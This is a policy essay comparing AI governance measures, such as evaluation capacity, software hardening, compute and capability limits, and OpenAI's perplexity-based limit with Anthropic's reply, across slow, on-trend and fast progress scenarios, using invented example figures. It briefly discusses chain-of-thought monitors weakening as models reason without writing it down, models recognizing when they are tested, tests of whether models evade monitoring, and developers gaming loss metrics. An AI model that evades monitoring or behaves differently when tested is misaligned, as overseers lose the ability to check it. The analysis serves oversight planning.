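A planner can run a much smaller test by hand. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6 points a year in a slow future, 14 in an on-trend one and 28 in a fast one, and that every 5 points again doubles the time horizon. The policy figures below are invented.

Public evaluation capacity fails in the fast future. Suppose the testing body can make its hardest tests 16 times as long each year, which is four doublings, or 20 points. It keeps up with slow and on-trend progress. If progress is fast, it falls 8 points further behind each year, and after two years the leading models can do tasks about nine times as long as those in its hardest tests. In the slow future the body has more staff than it needs, but the extra staff can check ordinary products.

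Sarma and colleagues count evaluation among the policies that are valuable on any timeline. That may be true, because even outdated tests can catch some problems. But a policy can have some value in every future and still fail to achieve its main purpose in one of them.

Hardening software against attack also fails in the fast future, though less completely. Suppose a country has 1,000 critical systems, such as hospital records and water plant controls, and can secure 250 a year. Suppose also that criminals will be able to break into the rest once the best models have gained 28 points. In the slow future, that gain takes almost five years, by which time all the systems are secure. It takes two years on trend, leaving 500 systems exposed, and one year in the fast future, leaving 750.

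The work already done still protects 250 systems in the fast future, and it is useful in the slow one because criminals attack software today. If defenders got each new model six months before attackers did, they could secure another 125 systems. But this policy does nothing about dangers that don't involve software flaws, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

A binding limit on frontier training, the training of the most capable models, could cap the computing power used in each training run. Such a cap does worst in the slow future, where it holds back useful models to prevent dangers that are still many years away. It can also fail in the fast future if better methods are driving progress. For example, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. For much the same reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz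 thinks that even an imperfect measure of ability would be better than computing power alone.

A limit on capability takes effect sooner when progress is faster. A limit set 28 points above today's best model would take effect after one year in the fast future, two years on trend and almost five in the slow one. It would therefore impose little burden for a long time in the slow future, and in the fast future it would apply when officials needed it most.

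This version fails when progress is fast and a strong rival doesn't accept the limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. If American developers stopped at the limit for a year, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would pass it five or six months before the year ended.

Chinese developers might not keep up that pace, because part of it comes from copying and learning from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that restrictions milder than a full stop, such as less computing power or less use of AI in AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

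Politicians may still refuse to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead should be, and none of them had a clear answer. If a government waits for a comfortable lead but always wants a larger one, it will never adopt a limit.

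| Policy | Slow | On trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation capacity | Works, with staff to spare | Works if developers give access | Fails as models outgrow the tests |
| Hardening software | All 1,000 systems secure in time | 500 exposed | Fails for 750 systems |
| Limit on computing power | Fails by blocking useful models | Buys time if the main countries join | Fails if better methods drive progress |
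| Limit on capability | Costs little for years | Takes effect after two years | Fails if a strong rival stays outside |

### Too weak for the worst case

Evaluation and hardening are the least controversial policies in the table, but both fail in the fast future. A government that adopted only these two would have no working policy in that future.

The same problem affects the policies that Sarma and colleagues recommend on every timeline. Expertise, evaluation, monitoring and forums all help a government learn what is happening, but none of them stops a company from training or using a dangerous system. A government that detects the danger still needs the legal power to act and a plan for using it, and both are much more controversial. Officials who require a policy to be acceptable even if AI progress is slow will tend to reject strong measures on that basis alone.

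Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and not in others. Planners therefore still need forecasts to decide which scenarios are more likely. They can reduce this need by combining policies that each fail in different futures. In the table, a capability limit complements evaluation and hardening because it gives both time to catch up, provided that rivals accept the limit.

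Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies forecast. On the shortest timelines, most of the forecasting research they propose wouldn't matter. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize whatever they can do quickly.

Some people go further and argue that most effort should go into preparing for short timelines, because it could make the greatest difference there. Suppose a project would cut the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points if powerful AI arrives within two years, when few others will have worked on the problem. If AI arrives later, others will have done most of the work anyway, and the project cuts the chance by only half a point. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the short timeline contributes

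0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points

to the project's expected benefit, and the long one contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The less likely future therefore accounts for more of the benefit.

But this holds only if the project is finished in time. If it takes three years to set up, it achieves nothing on the short timeline, and only the 0.4 remains. The argument therefore supports quick measures, such as giving existing testers legal access to developers' internal models, rather than a new institution that needs three years to hire its staff.

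### Separate bets or one compromise

A government or a funder could also back several specialised policies instead of looking for one that suits every future. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think a middle ground between their view of AI and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find. If so, a policy designed to suit both views might not work well under either.

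Separate bets do better than a compromise only if each can achieve enough with part of the money. Suppose a compromise project would use the whole budget and have a 40% chance of success in each of three futures. The same budget could instead be split equally among three specialised projects, each useful in only one future. The separate projects are the better choice whichever future occurs if each has a 60% chance of success in its own future, but the compromise is better if that chance is only 30%.

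Suppose the payoffs used earlier for the three testing plans grow in proportion to spending. Putting half the budget into waiting and half into the bet on fast progress then yields 5, 4.5 and −1 in the three futures. Putting the whole budget into building capacity yields 7, 6 and 2, which is better than the mixture in all three.

Research funders are well placed to make separate bets, because one success can be enough and the projects don't interfere with each other. Sarma and colleagues give similar advice on investment, caring less about whether each investor hedges than about whether investors as a whole are prepared for different timelines. A legislature has less freedom to do this, because although it can fund several kinds of research, it can't both limit training and leave it unrestricted.

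### Limits tied to perplexity

A government can, however, adopt a strict policy that applies only after AI reaches some trigger. The most prominent recent proposal of this kind came from OpenAI in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, and would then set the next limit.

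Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. If the loss is L, the perplexity is e^L, and a lower value means better predictions. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's best argument for a limit on perplexity is that it could stop developers before they reach abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Nobody knew beforehand at what loss OpenAI's models would begin to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

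But if nobody can predict which abilities appear at which level, it is also hard to know where to set the limit. Pachocki acknowledges a related problem, that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If the floor is 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38% of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.30, it closes only 13%. Near the floor, a small drop in loss could correspond to a large gain in ability.

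OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the proposal a week later. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to be based on how well people can monitor AI systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out. These monitors become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

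This has the outline of an adaptive plan but lacks most of the details. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports, and Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it. Without these details, a company could declare the conditions met whenever it wanted to continue.

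### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

One objection to a limit on loss is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself and wanted to use other measurements as well, so the objection applies mainly to a limit on loss alone.

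Kaplan's warning about gaming the limit is harder to answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as capable, avoiding the limit with almost no downside. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because OpenAI measures loss on its own private code.

Adding other measures helps only if the rule combines them well. If a limit applies only when all three measures pass their thresholds, a developer can escape it by manipulating one. If it applies when any one of them does, the developer has to manipulate all three, but false alarms become more common. If each measure has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 27%. That is probably too high for a lasting ban but may be acceptable for a short pause.

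Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks for a score, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has a larger pretrained model. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested, so the lower score is weak evidence that larger models are safer.

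He would combine a score for the finished model's ability, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. Kaplan and Pachocki each favour a measure their own company already uses, which is another reason to involve outsiders.

Amodei has proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Public agencies or licensed testers could also block a model's training or release. If a company took six months to build each successor and couldn't start until a 90-day wait had ended, each cycle would take nine months and progress would be a third slower. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could use older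 models during the wait.

### Automatic responses and reviews

Sarma and colleagues doubt that any indicator should trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, experts dispute what it means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would instead use triggers to prompt a review. For example, if AI systems automated more than half of AI research, officials would have to reconsider any plan that assumed a long timeline.

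The history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against automatic triggers, though, because governments had not committed to act if AI passed those exams. It may even show why a commitment is necessary.

In *The newsletter at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize a different objection: no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It can still be useful if it marks the latest point at which a government can start preparing and still finish in time.

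Reviews also take time, and the delay matters more when progress is faster. During a six-month review, the best models gain 3 points in the slow future and 14 in the fast one. A 14-point gain makes the time horizon about seven times as long. Automatic responses are therefore most valuable when progress is fast, but a mistaken response could do a lot of damage if officials can't easily reverse it.

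A government could let a trigger start only inexpensive or temporary measures, such as outside tests and a 60-day pause, and require officials to decide on a lasting limit before the pause ends. In the fast future, a pause observed by every leading developer would prevent a gain of nearly 5 points, or about one doubling of the time horizon. In the slow future, a false alarm would delay only about one point of progress.
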